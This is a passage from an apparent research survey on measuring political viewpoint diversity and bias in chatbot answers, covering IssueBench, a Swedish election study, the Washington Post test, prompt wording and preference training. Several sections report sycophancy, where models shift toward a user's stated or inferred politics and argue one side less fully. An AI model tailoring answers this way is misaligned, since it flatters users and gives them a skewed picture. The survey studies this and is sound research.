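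If answers with the same frame have a similarity of 1 and answers with different frames have a similarity of 0, the nonzero eigenvalues equal each frame's share of the answers. The Vendi score is then the Hill number of order 1, which is 1.8 for the model with one dominant economic frame. With real embeddings, similarities fall between 0 and 1. For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2, so the score ranges from 1 for identical answers to 2 for unrelated ones.

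These scores can understate disagreement because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. Wright and colleagues compared a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory with one saying that he was not, and got a similarity of 0.94. When they instead changed "information theory" to "quantum theory", the similarity to the original was 0.805. The Vendi score would therefore be higher for the change of subject (1.38) than for the contradiction (1.14).

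Diversity scores based on embeddings can miss disagreement, especially on contested questions, where opponents use nearly the same words. An embedding model may represent "Refugees push down local wages" and "Refugees do not push down local wages" almost identically, so a set of answers split evenly between them could get a very low diversity score.

Grouping claims by mutual entailment avoids this problem, because a claim never follows from its own denial. When Wright and colleagues had a model judge check the groups, it rated those based on entailment 4.17 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.48 for groups based on similarity alone. But the judge also found that 13.8% of the ungrouped claims it examined belonged in an existing group, compared with 0.4% for the similarity method. Entailment grouping therefore separates some claims that mean the same thing, which makes answers look more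 varied than they are.

### Claims in 1.7 million answers

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025 on 155 topics. Thirty of the topics are general issues, including same-sex marriage and universal basic income. The rest are people and events from 12 countries, such as Diego Maradona and the Dreyfus affair. Each model received 200 different requests about each topic, such as a request for an essay. It answered each request twice, once from memory and once with passages from the web. The resulting 1.7 million answers contained 70 million claims.

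For comparison, the team took the top 40 Google results for each topic. These pages had an average effective number of 3,110 claims per topic at order 1, 19% more than the best model, GPT-5, which had 2,621. The real gap is probably larger, because the search results were a less complete sample than the models' answers.

Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o. Access to web passages added about 657 to an average effective number of 940. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of the common material. Whether models seem to have improved depends on the measure, however. When Wright and colleagues applied average embedding similarity to the same answers, they saw no difference by size or web access and little change over time except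 in Gemma 1 and GPT-5.

The 2,621 claims do not amount to 2,621 viewpoints, because most claims about a topic take no position, and a model could raise its total by adding dates, minor details or mistakes. Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy and relevance. A narrower analysis of their general issues could keep only the reasons for and against a policy.

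The 200 requests also differed from one another. A model that wrote the same essay every time it was asked for an essay, and the same speech every time it was asked for a speech, would score well if the essay and speech made different claims. A person who repeats one question might therefore see much less variety than users who ask for different things. In the web access test, the researchers also shuffled the order of the most relevant passages between requests, which may account for some of the gain.

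The web passages came from searches in the American region, and they increased variety more for topics from some countries, including the United States and India, than for others. Wright and colleagues also matched the claims that models made from memory, in English, to Wikipedia articles. For five of eight countries, the answers covered a significantly wider range of claims from English Wikipedia than from the local-language version. The local version was not significantly better represented for any country. A model can therefore make many different claims about a country's history and still leave out much of how people there describe it.

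### Similarity within and between models

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and one another comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. The main paper details 25 of these models, each of which answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

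Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. More surprisingly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared several phrases in their advertisements for an iPhone case.

These figures are far above the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, partly because random pairs usually answer different requests, while two answers to one request always share a subject and some vocabulary. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took answers to the same request that expressed different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

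The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. The similarity between models is harder to interpret because its lower end, 0.71, is about what two answers with different ideas would produce. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, which would show how much people repeat one another.

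The two teams also disagree about the most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind*, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, one for "time is a river" and a smaller one for "time is a weaver". They shared a set of answers from 43 models with Schaeffer and colleagues, who relabelled them and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers were even more concentrated than two groups would suggest, but they also included many rare metaphors. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

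Of the 750 answers in their own sample, 132 listed several metaphors, and most of these came from 5 of the 15 models. Including those lists raised the effective number from 1.86 to 6.23. The same could happen with a contested question. If a model set out the same six views of the death penalty in every answer, a program that compares whole answers would score it as perfectly repetitive, yet each user would see more views than they would from a model that picks one at random. Measures of repetition therefore need to be paired with a count of the viewpoints in each answer.

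Jiang and colleagues classified 58% of their requests as creative writing, so repetition in the answers, even when measured carefully, is only limited evidence of repetition on political questions. A model that keeps using the same metaphor for time may still vary its arguments about abortion.

### Shared stances in IssueBench

For political issues, researchers more often sort answers by stance. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.49 million prompts, which combine 212 issues with about 3,900 templates for writing tasks, both taken from real conversations with chatbots. Each issue has neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

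Röttger and colleagues tested ten models on a subset of 636,000 prompts. A model judge then gave each answer one of six labels: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or refusal. The team counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral version of that issue had the same label. GPT-4o-mini had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues.

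These counts show that GPT-4o-mini's central position on 69 of the 180 issues, including the ethics of abortion, comes from neutral texts, since neutral was its most common label on those issues. It mostly wrote in favour on 67 issues and against on 44. Some of these one-sided results are unsurprising, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree.

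Röttger and colleagues compared models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of two models' pooled answers minus the average entropy of each model's own. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 when the two models' shares of answers are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The invented Models P and R, which preferred the economic and moral frames respectively, have a divergence of 0.62. In IssueBench, every pair of models averaged below 0.03 across the issues.

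Pooling two models multiplies their typical effective number of stances by 2 raised to the power of the divergence. For the two least similar models in the study, this factor is 2^0.03, or 1.02, so a user who consulted both would raise the effective number by only about 2%. The biggest differences were on internet restrictions in China and on China's political system, where Qwen and DeepSeek were less critical than the American models.

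The similarity might also depend on asking in English. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) extends the comparison to English and Chinese, using 36,000 prompts on 60 political issues from US and Chinese news. Prompt language mattered most on issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights. On American governance and foreign policy, a model's country of origin predicted its answers better.

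On 20 of the IssueBench issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters who had answered questions on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. On the ethics of the death penalty, Democratic voters scored −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 because almost equal numbers took each side. A model that wrote only neutral essays would nearly match that score without expressing most of those voters' views.

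IssueBench records only stance, so two models that take each stance equally often could still give different reasons. Its templated prompts are another limitation. Chalkidis extended the method beyond writing tasks and found that prompts written entirely by a language model gave more accurate estimates of stance than templated ones.

### Swedish politics and the middle ground

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues applied the IssueBench method to 107 Swedish policy proposals before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined the proposals with 77 writing tasks, used three versions of each prompt, and gave every version once to each of six models, which produced 148,302 texts in Swedish. The team reports in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models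 often end up near the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok as the exception.

A model's score on an issue is the average rating of its texts, from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against). Bruinsma and colleagues warn that a score near 0 can come from neutral texts or from opposed texts that cancel out. Their results for a proposed third legal gender illustrate this. Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. Its score is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 = −0.46, which looks like mild opposition. But its effective number of stances at order 1 is 4.1 out of 5, so the texts varied widely. A model that wrote the same mildly critical text every time could have a similar score and an effective number of 1.

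For all 107 proposals, the published counts show which label, if any, made up at least half of each model's answers to the neutral version:

| Model | In favour | Neutral | Against | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 0 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
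| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0 | 48 |

GPT's central position comes mainly from neutral texts. Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral had no majority label on about half the proposals, so their averages combine texts with different labels. Those texts may not oppose one another, because a model can also lack a majority when its answers are split among "only in favour", "mostly in favour" and "neutral". The share of texts with each label on every issue would show whether they do.

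No model opposed any proposal in a majority of its answers, although some of the proposals conflict. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. One explanation is that the neutral version of a prompt could still ask for a favourable text, such as an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that supports both left-wing and right-wing proposals when asked will look centrist over the whole set, even if each text is one-sided.

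The comparison with parties has a similar problem. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every issue and averaged its distance from the model. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 throughout, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. It would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whichever side that party took on each issue. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant.

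Grok's difference from the others is easier to trust because it went in the same political direction across proposals. Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. It was also more favourable to deportation for minor offences and to a ban on burqas in public. It opposed a third legal gender but strongly supported repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, which can't be explained by a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes.

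The September version is a preliminary draft, and the researchers had not yet checked its labels, which come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, against human coders. They sent each prompt once, at the lowest randomness setting, so the study shows how answers vary between writing tasks but not what a user would get by repeating a question. Chalmers University of Technology adds that the experiment left out the user's earlier messages, which are part of a real conversation.

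### Comparison with people

A model's repetitiveness matters less if people repeat one another just as much. The first large comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), introduced OpinionQA, which uses survey questions to compare the distribution of models' answers with those of American demographic groups. It found large discrepancies. But multiple-choice answers show only positions, not the reasons for them.

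The later Community Alignment study (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about what they would like to read. Their preferences varied substantially, while the models' answers were relatively homogeneous. The study is good evidence that one standard answer can't suit everybody, but weaker evidence about how varied people's own answers would be, because people chose among answers while the models wrote them.

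Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compare model and human responses on three creative tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter stories. For each task, they split the human responses into two equal samples. One served as the reference, and the other showed how much of the reference a second group of people would cover. Five open models then produced the same number of responses.

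The researchers used an embedding model to place all the responses in a shared space, and counted a human response as covered if a language model's response was close enough to it. For example, people asked about uses for a rope might suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows, making a swing and wearing it as a belt, while a model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using it as a whip. The model covers three of the four human ideas, or 75%, because lassoing cattle is close enough to lassoing cows. Two of the model's three ideas match a human one, and this share serves the same purpose as validity in a coverage test.

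| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Second group of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 21% | 50% | 89% |
| Ten unrelated words | 22% | 55% | 89% |
| Harry Potter stories | 40% | 53% | 89% |

A matched human sample is a fairer standard for a model than 100% coverage, because even a second group of people left out about a tenth of the reference responses. The models still fell far short of that standard, and they missed unusual responses more often than typical ones. Raising the temperature improved their coverage considerably, but more of their suggestions then matched no human response.

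Adding more models helped less and less, and the pooled answers still covered less than one group of people did. Pooling had a larger effect on OvertonBench, where eight models together covered 0.69 of the viewpoints, compared with about 0.39 for a typical model. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't settle how useful a second chatbot is to someone with a political question.

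Yang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For the Harry Potter task, they compared complete stories by models with excerpts that fans had written for other fans, which may explain part of the gap between models and fans. *Argument Collapse* compares debate essays, so it is closer to contested questions.

To use this method on contested social questions, researchers would need to sort both the model's and people's essays by viewpoint, so that opposing views don't count as matches. Yang and colleagues had human and model raters check 600 of their closest pairs. The raters judged 77% of the covered rope ideas clearly similar to their match, but only 32% of the covered Harry Potter passages clearly similar in their events. An embedding could make the same kind of mistake by matching a model's essay against the death penalty with a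 person's essay for it, which would count the person's view as covered. With the essays sorted by viewpoint, the second group of people would still show how much coverage to expect.

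## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The same model can look one-sided or balanced depending on how researchers word the request. In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six chatbots and found that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. In a replication with fewer restrictions and a shorter list of questions, the figure for the same model fell to 15.8%.

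### The Washington Post test and its replication

The Post asked each model 30 political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both sides in 93% of its answers.

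The answers the Post collected differed from ordinary chatbot answers because its system prompt told the models to write at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, give "the essay" no title and not mention the instructions. The replication used the same system prompt with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got results similar to the Post's, and then removed the restrictions in stages.

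| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication, same system prompt | similar | 38.0% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The test removes the word limit and then the rest of the system prompt, while keeping the questions the same. Both models included right-leaning arguments more often when the prompt did not set the length and style of their answers.

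Dropping the fringe questions gives no new information about either model, because the replication only removed some of the answers it had already collected without a system prompt. It kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The published percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before the cut and 95 after it. On those counts, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers before the cut and 15 after it, so 36 of its 55 discarded answers were left-only. Claude gave 14 left-only answers before the cut and none after it.

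Excluding questions based on how popular each view is makes sense for a test of partisan bias. The Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, which most Republicans would also reject, so an answer that gives only the left's view is weak evidence of partisan bias. The exclusion makes less sense for a test of viewpoint diversity, because it removes the questions on which one view is rare. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquest, which was that it could strengthen the US economy.

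Gemini's results show that 30 words have room for an argument on each side. The word limit is therefore also a useful measure of which arguments a model keeps when space is short, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's word limits were, though it does not measure what people normally read.

The replication also tested the sentences of the system prompt separately. The ban on a title seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests a text that argues for one side. The differences were within the margin of error, so this explanation is a guess. It is worth checking in other studies, since Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan gave similar instructions.

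An answer can present both sides and still favor one. In the replication, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, therefore rescored the answers to the remaining questions by a stricter standard. An answer counted as leaning left if it favored the left-leaning arguments or gave the right-leaning ones no substantive consideration. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's leaned left. Only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers, and none of Claude's, failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance, so most of the remaining lean came from giving left-leaning arguments more emphasis.

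When answers were rated on their overall position, including evidence, framing and recommendations, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's were left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. 81.1% of Claude's answers showed no partisan preference. Both judges come from the companies whose models they rated, but the author also checked samples by hand. The stricter standard applies a different definition of a lean to the same model and questions.

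### Forced choices and free answers

Earlier tests restricted answers much more than the Post did. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the test's four options, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral point.

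The team gave ten models the same propositions and options without pressing them to choose one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked a single option, while the most compliant model, from Mistral, did so 75.8% of the time. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the answers that did not fit the format. The models argued for both sides in 63 of them, argued for one side in 22, and refused in only 6. Forcing a choice therefore discards many of the answers that matter most for viewpoint diversity and records positions that the models did not take when they were free to answer differently.

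The results also depended on how researchers pressured the models to choose. Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The two GPT-4 models rarely complied, whatever the threat.

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" each proposition, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass in 2020. Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

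A model's answer can also depend on whether the format is multiple-choice or free text. In the word-swapping study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, answers in the two formats from seven open-weight models fell on the same side of an issue in 70.6% of matched cases. Swapping a loaded term usually had more effect on multiple-choice answers, while adding a loaded assumption usually had more effect on free text. A multiple-choice questionnaire can therefore overstate a model's sensitivity to loaded terms and understate its sensitivity to loaded assumptions.

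The kind of political question can also change which way a model appears to lean. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, and their answers agreed most with politicians on the left. Nine leading models did not show the same leftward pattern when they voted on 48 real Swiss referenda. Two of the nine voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. Such a model would look left-wing on a questionnaire that mostly proposed right-wing reforms, and vice versa.

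### Prompts that carry a stance

Open-ended questions avoid forced choices, but researchers need thousands of them and usually write them by filling in templates. The phrase that replaces X in a template such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" must also fit the grammar of every other template. Chalkidis compared template prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from detailed instructions and examples of real requests. Each set had 2,700 prompts on three policy issues and three international conflicts, and covered requests for writing help, information and the model's opinion.

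The neutral prompts were meant to favour neither side. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT 5.4 mini's average position was 0.48 points from neutral on the templated prompts and 0.07 on the model-written ones. Chalkidis averaged these distances over 18 combinations of topic and type of request, and the templated prompts gave the larger distance in 14.

Two topics, climate change and the war in Ukraine, accounted for 85% of the difference. In requests for information about climate change, the neutral templates gave a lean of −1.63 towards urgent action, compared with −0.39 for the model-written prompts. Chalkidis traces the gap to phrases such as "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presuppose that a response is needed. Human readers reacted to some of the phrases in the same way, taking a question about the "seriousness" of a problem as a sign that the writer thought it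 serious.

Nobody knows GPT 5.4 mini's true position, so the study can't show directly that 0.07 is the better estimate. The argument for 0.07 is that it comes from more realistic prompts. Three people ranked prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them, with 1 as the most realistic. Real prompts had an average rank of 1.25, model-written ones 1.26 and templated ones 1.53. But a model can answer some realistic prompts without taking a side, such as a model-written one that asked how media in different countries were covering a war. Questions like this may account for some of the neutrality. The comparison also covers only English prompts and two models, GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, which showed similar patterns.

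Real users often reveal a stance in their questions, and models respond to it unevenly. On a scale where negative scores favour more open immigration policies, GPT 5.4 mini averaged −0.78 on model-written requests for information that assumed immigration was good, and −0.04, almost neutral, on those that assumed the opposite. A supporter of immigration would therefore tend to get agreement, while an opponent would get an even-handed answer. On most other topics too, the model moved towards the user's stance only when it already leaned that way.

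Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a similar imbalance across more models. Compared with neutral survey questions, wording from one designated side of each issue, usually the more liberal one, moved answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, while wording from the other side moved them by 0.23. They added a political assumption to each question, so that one version about immigration stressed pressure on public services and the other stressed economic growth. Answers to the two versions differed by 1.14 points, compared with 0.74 when a term was swapped. Part of this difference may come from models responding to the assumption itself rather than changing their view of the policy.

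The same study put a short biography of the user before each survey question. Models' answers to self-described liberals and self-described conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, while the user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. People who state their politics are therefore likely to hear more of what they already think, and PluralEval found that they also get fewer opposing opinions.

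A test without a biography may not avoid this problem. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model may infer who is asking from the questions. Someone who sends a chatbot 62 propositions from a political questionnaire is probably a researcher, and the model may answer accordingly. The paper tests this by giving six models the same questions and changing only the stated identity of the person asking. If its argument is right, a default score describes how a model answers one kind of user.

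### The language of the prompt

Translating a question also rewords it. In *Clash of Languages* (November 2026), systematic variance made up only 12% of the total variance in models' neutral points. The prompt's language accounted for about 7% of the total, and the choice of model for between 1% and 2%. The 88% that was not systematic was among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, each written for a different prompt. One prompt might ask for a news article about climate change and mitigation, and another for a summary of the economic arguments.

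The paper attributes this spread to the wording of the prompts, because it was just as large at a temperature of 0, where a model makes almost no random choices. Some of the spread is probably measurement error, since the method often misplaces individual passages. By the paper's own breakdown, prompts could explain at most 45% of it. Wording still had a clear effect in a simpler comparison, where replacing a neutral phrase such as "about" with "regarding" or "on the topic of" moved the neutral point by 0.16 units on average. Changing the model moved it by 0.09 and changing the language by 0.28.

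No language leaned consistently to one side. Most of the effect came from particular combinations of language and topic, and two languages that were far apart on democracy could be close together, or in the opposite order, on another issue. Researchers therefore can't correct for a language by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. They also don't know how much of the effect comes from the languages themselves rather than the translations, since all 11 models received the same translations and a different translator might have chosen words with other associations.

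The strength of a model's argument can also depend on whether the prompt asks for the case for or against something. A model judge compared pairs of passages in which the same model argued each side, and rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. In those pairs, it rated the passage in favour as better 11.5 times as often as the passage against. The imbalance was greatest on gender, immigration and climate change for all 11 models. A user who asks for the case against a policy on one of these subjects may get a weaker argument than someone who asks for the case in favour, so researchers need to test both requests.

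### What a model can say and what it says by default

A view missing from a model's usual answer may be one the model can't or won't express, or one it leaves out unless asked. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) gives examples from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. When asked whether to keep the death penalty, an Alibaba model argued for abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. A Google model gave a two-sided answer to the same question after the researchers told it to be neutral. Because the two examples come from different models, the instruction may not explain the difference, but across the study people found answers less slanted when the prompt asked for neutrality.

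In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) measured the range of positions a model will argue for, which they call its political Overton window. They asked 27 models to write a short essay on each of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test, first with no role and then in eight extreme roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with its proposition, and they used the ratings to place the model on the compass for each role. The window is the percentage of the compass's area that these positions cover.

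The windows covered from 0.3% of the compass for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the table, which shows some of the results, negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

| Model | Default, economic | Default, social | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
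| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |

A model's default position is a poor guide to the range of positions it will argue for. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 had almost the same default, but Gemini would argue for a far wider range of positions. DeepSeek-R1 started close to the centre and barely moved from it. GPT-5 mini had one of the most left-libertarian defaults in the study and also one of the widest ranges. Users who asked it for a conservative argument could often get one, but an open question would usually produce the opposing view.

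Most models did not reach the authoritarian positions or the combination of free markets and social liberty. Debevc and colleagues also found the authoritarian left hard to elicit from eight open-weight models. A narrow window can mean that a model refused, played the role badly, or softened the position, and its area alone doesn't show which. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi ran nearly all the models at a temperature of 0 and took no repeated samples, so the edges of each window are approximate. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

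The window records which positions a model expresses, but not the reasons it gives or how well it argues for each position. A model could cover most of the compass with economic arguments alone, by arguing for higher taxes in one role and lower taxes in another. The newer results from Chalkidis suggest that the quality of support can differ even when a model agrees to help. When the model-written prompts asked for texts on immigration, GPT 5.4 mini wrote for both sides, but less fully for users who wanted stricter policies (an average of +0.85) than for users who favoured more open ones (−1.82).

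Asking a model for variety without naming a position has little effect. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 contested questions from real chatbot users to seven models, extracted each opinion from the models' answers and measured how far apart the opinions were in meaning. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference to this distance, and neither did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0.

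Yao found that a one-sentence persona prompt, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", increased the spread of opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simple methods. Adding name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably increase the spread further, and reduced it for three of the models. A 150-word life story recovered some of the loss. The demographic details may have reduced the spread by bringing out stereotypes, like the flattened portraits of social groups that Wang and colleagues found.

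The number of personas mattered more than the detail in each one. Yao divided 20 personas into four groups of five, and between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Chance alone would produce about 30%. Asking the model a neutral follow-up question, such as what other thoughts it had, also brought out more opinions. This is probably the easiest method for ordinary users, who are unlikely to write 20 personas before asking a question.

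These results seem to conflict with *Argument Collapse*, where an instruction to vary the arguments worked well, but the two studies set up their requests differently. Kim and colleagues asked for several essays on one question, so the model could make each essay differ from the last. Yao added a general instruction to separate requests. A model that answers 20 separate requests does not have access to its other answers, so it can draw on the same "diverse perspectives" every time.

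Yao measured distance in meaning with embeddings, which often differ more when the subject changes than when the position does. For example, a teacher persona might mention classrooms and a nurse persona hospitals without either taking a new position. In a small blind comparison, people judged answers from the one-sentence personas to be broader 38% of the time and answers from personas with added demographic details to be broader 29% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Yao did not compare the answers with the opinions of real teachers and nurses.

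A view that a model gives only on request helps only people who already know it exists, so a wide range of views on request doesn't make up for a narrow default answer. That range is still useful to someone who wants help with an unpopular argument or wants to understand an opponent. A good test therefore measures both and reports them separately, using a plain question for the default answer and a question that names a position or role for the range.

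### Controls for a sound test

Several wordings are the most important control. Suppose a model's average score differs between wordings with a variance of *B*, and its answers to any one wording vary around their average with a variance of *V*. If researchers use *w* randomly chosen wordings and collect *r* answers to each, the variance of the overall average is:

variance of the average = *B* / *w* + *V* / (*w* × *r*)

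Suppose the variance between wordings (*B*) is 0.30 and the variance between answers to the same wording (*V*) is 0.10, on a scale from −2 to +2. With 100 answers to one wording, the variance of the average answer is 0.30 + 0.001 = 0.301, so the standard error is 0.55. With five answers to each of 20 wordings, the variance is 0.015 + 0.001 = 0.016, and the standard error falls to 0.13. Both tests use 100 answers, but repeating a single wording hardly reduces the error because every answer shares any slant in that wording. The wordings should include both directions of the question, such as keeping and abolishing the death penalty, and people from each side should check that the neutral versions read as neutral.

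The main test should let models answer at their natural length, with no word limit or instructions about style. Researchers can ask for short answers in a separate condition to find out what a model drops first. They should choose the questions before seeing any answers. If they later remove any questions, they should report results for the full set too, so that readers can tell whether a change in the results comes from the model's behaviour or from the new list.

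Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether it would give another view. Debevc and colleagues conclude that running a questionnaire once gives an unreliable estimate of a model's position, and warn that a temperature of 0 can hide the variety in its answers while exaggerating the effect of the prompt. Five repeats may be enough to estimate an average over many wordings, but not to find rare views. If a model gives an argument in one answer out of ten, five repeats will miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and 30 repeats will miss it 4% of the time.

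## What post-training does to variety

When researchers ask a base model the same question many times, its answers vary widely, partly because some are useless. After post-training, the model gives better answers, but they are much more alike. Researchers disagree about whether post-training removes some viewpoints or teaches the model to combine in one long answer the viewpoints that the base model spread over several.

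### How preference training favours a few answers

Preference training raises the probability of answers that people rate highly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that the text stays fluent. For a given question, let *b*(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives answer *y*, *r*(*y*) the predicted rating of that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The trained model's best probabilities, *t*(*y*), are then:

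*t*(*y*) = *b*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*) / β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model gives two answers about admitting refugees, an economic one and a moral one, each half the time. When raters compare them, 55% prefer the economic answer and 45% the moral one. The usual statistical model of such comparisons sets the gap between the two ratings at ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. In the trained model, the economic answer is therefore e^(0.20 / β) times as likely as the moral one, where β is the weight of the training penalty for departing from the base model.

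| Penalty β | Economic answer | Moral answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

A penalty of 1 happens to reproduce the raters' split. With a weaker penalty, the model almost always gives the answer that a slight majority of raters preferred, even though almost half preferred the other one. With no penalty, the best policy is to always give the top-rated answer. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

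Raters' taste for familiar text can have the same effect even when two answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They treat a text's probability under the base model as a measure of how familiar it is, and write the rating as *q*(*y*) + α ln *b*(*y*), where *q* is the answer's real quality and α the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula gives, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

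*t*(*y*) ∝ *b*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(*q*(*y*) / β)

When α is twice β, the exponent is 3. If the base model gives the economic answer 60% of the time and the moral answer 40%, and the two are of equal quality, their shares become proportional to 0.60³ = 0.216 and 0.40³ = 0.064. The economic answer's share therefore rises from 60% to 77%.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked equally correct and checked whether the more probable answer got a higher rating for helpfulness. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. But α may include some real quality, because a clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct one. The data also don't isolate contested questions, where raters would favour familiar arguments if the theory is right.

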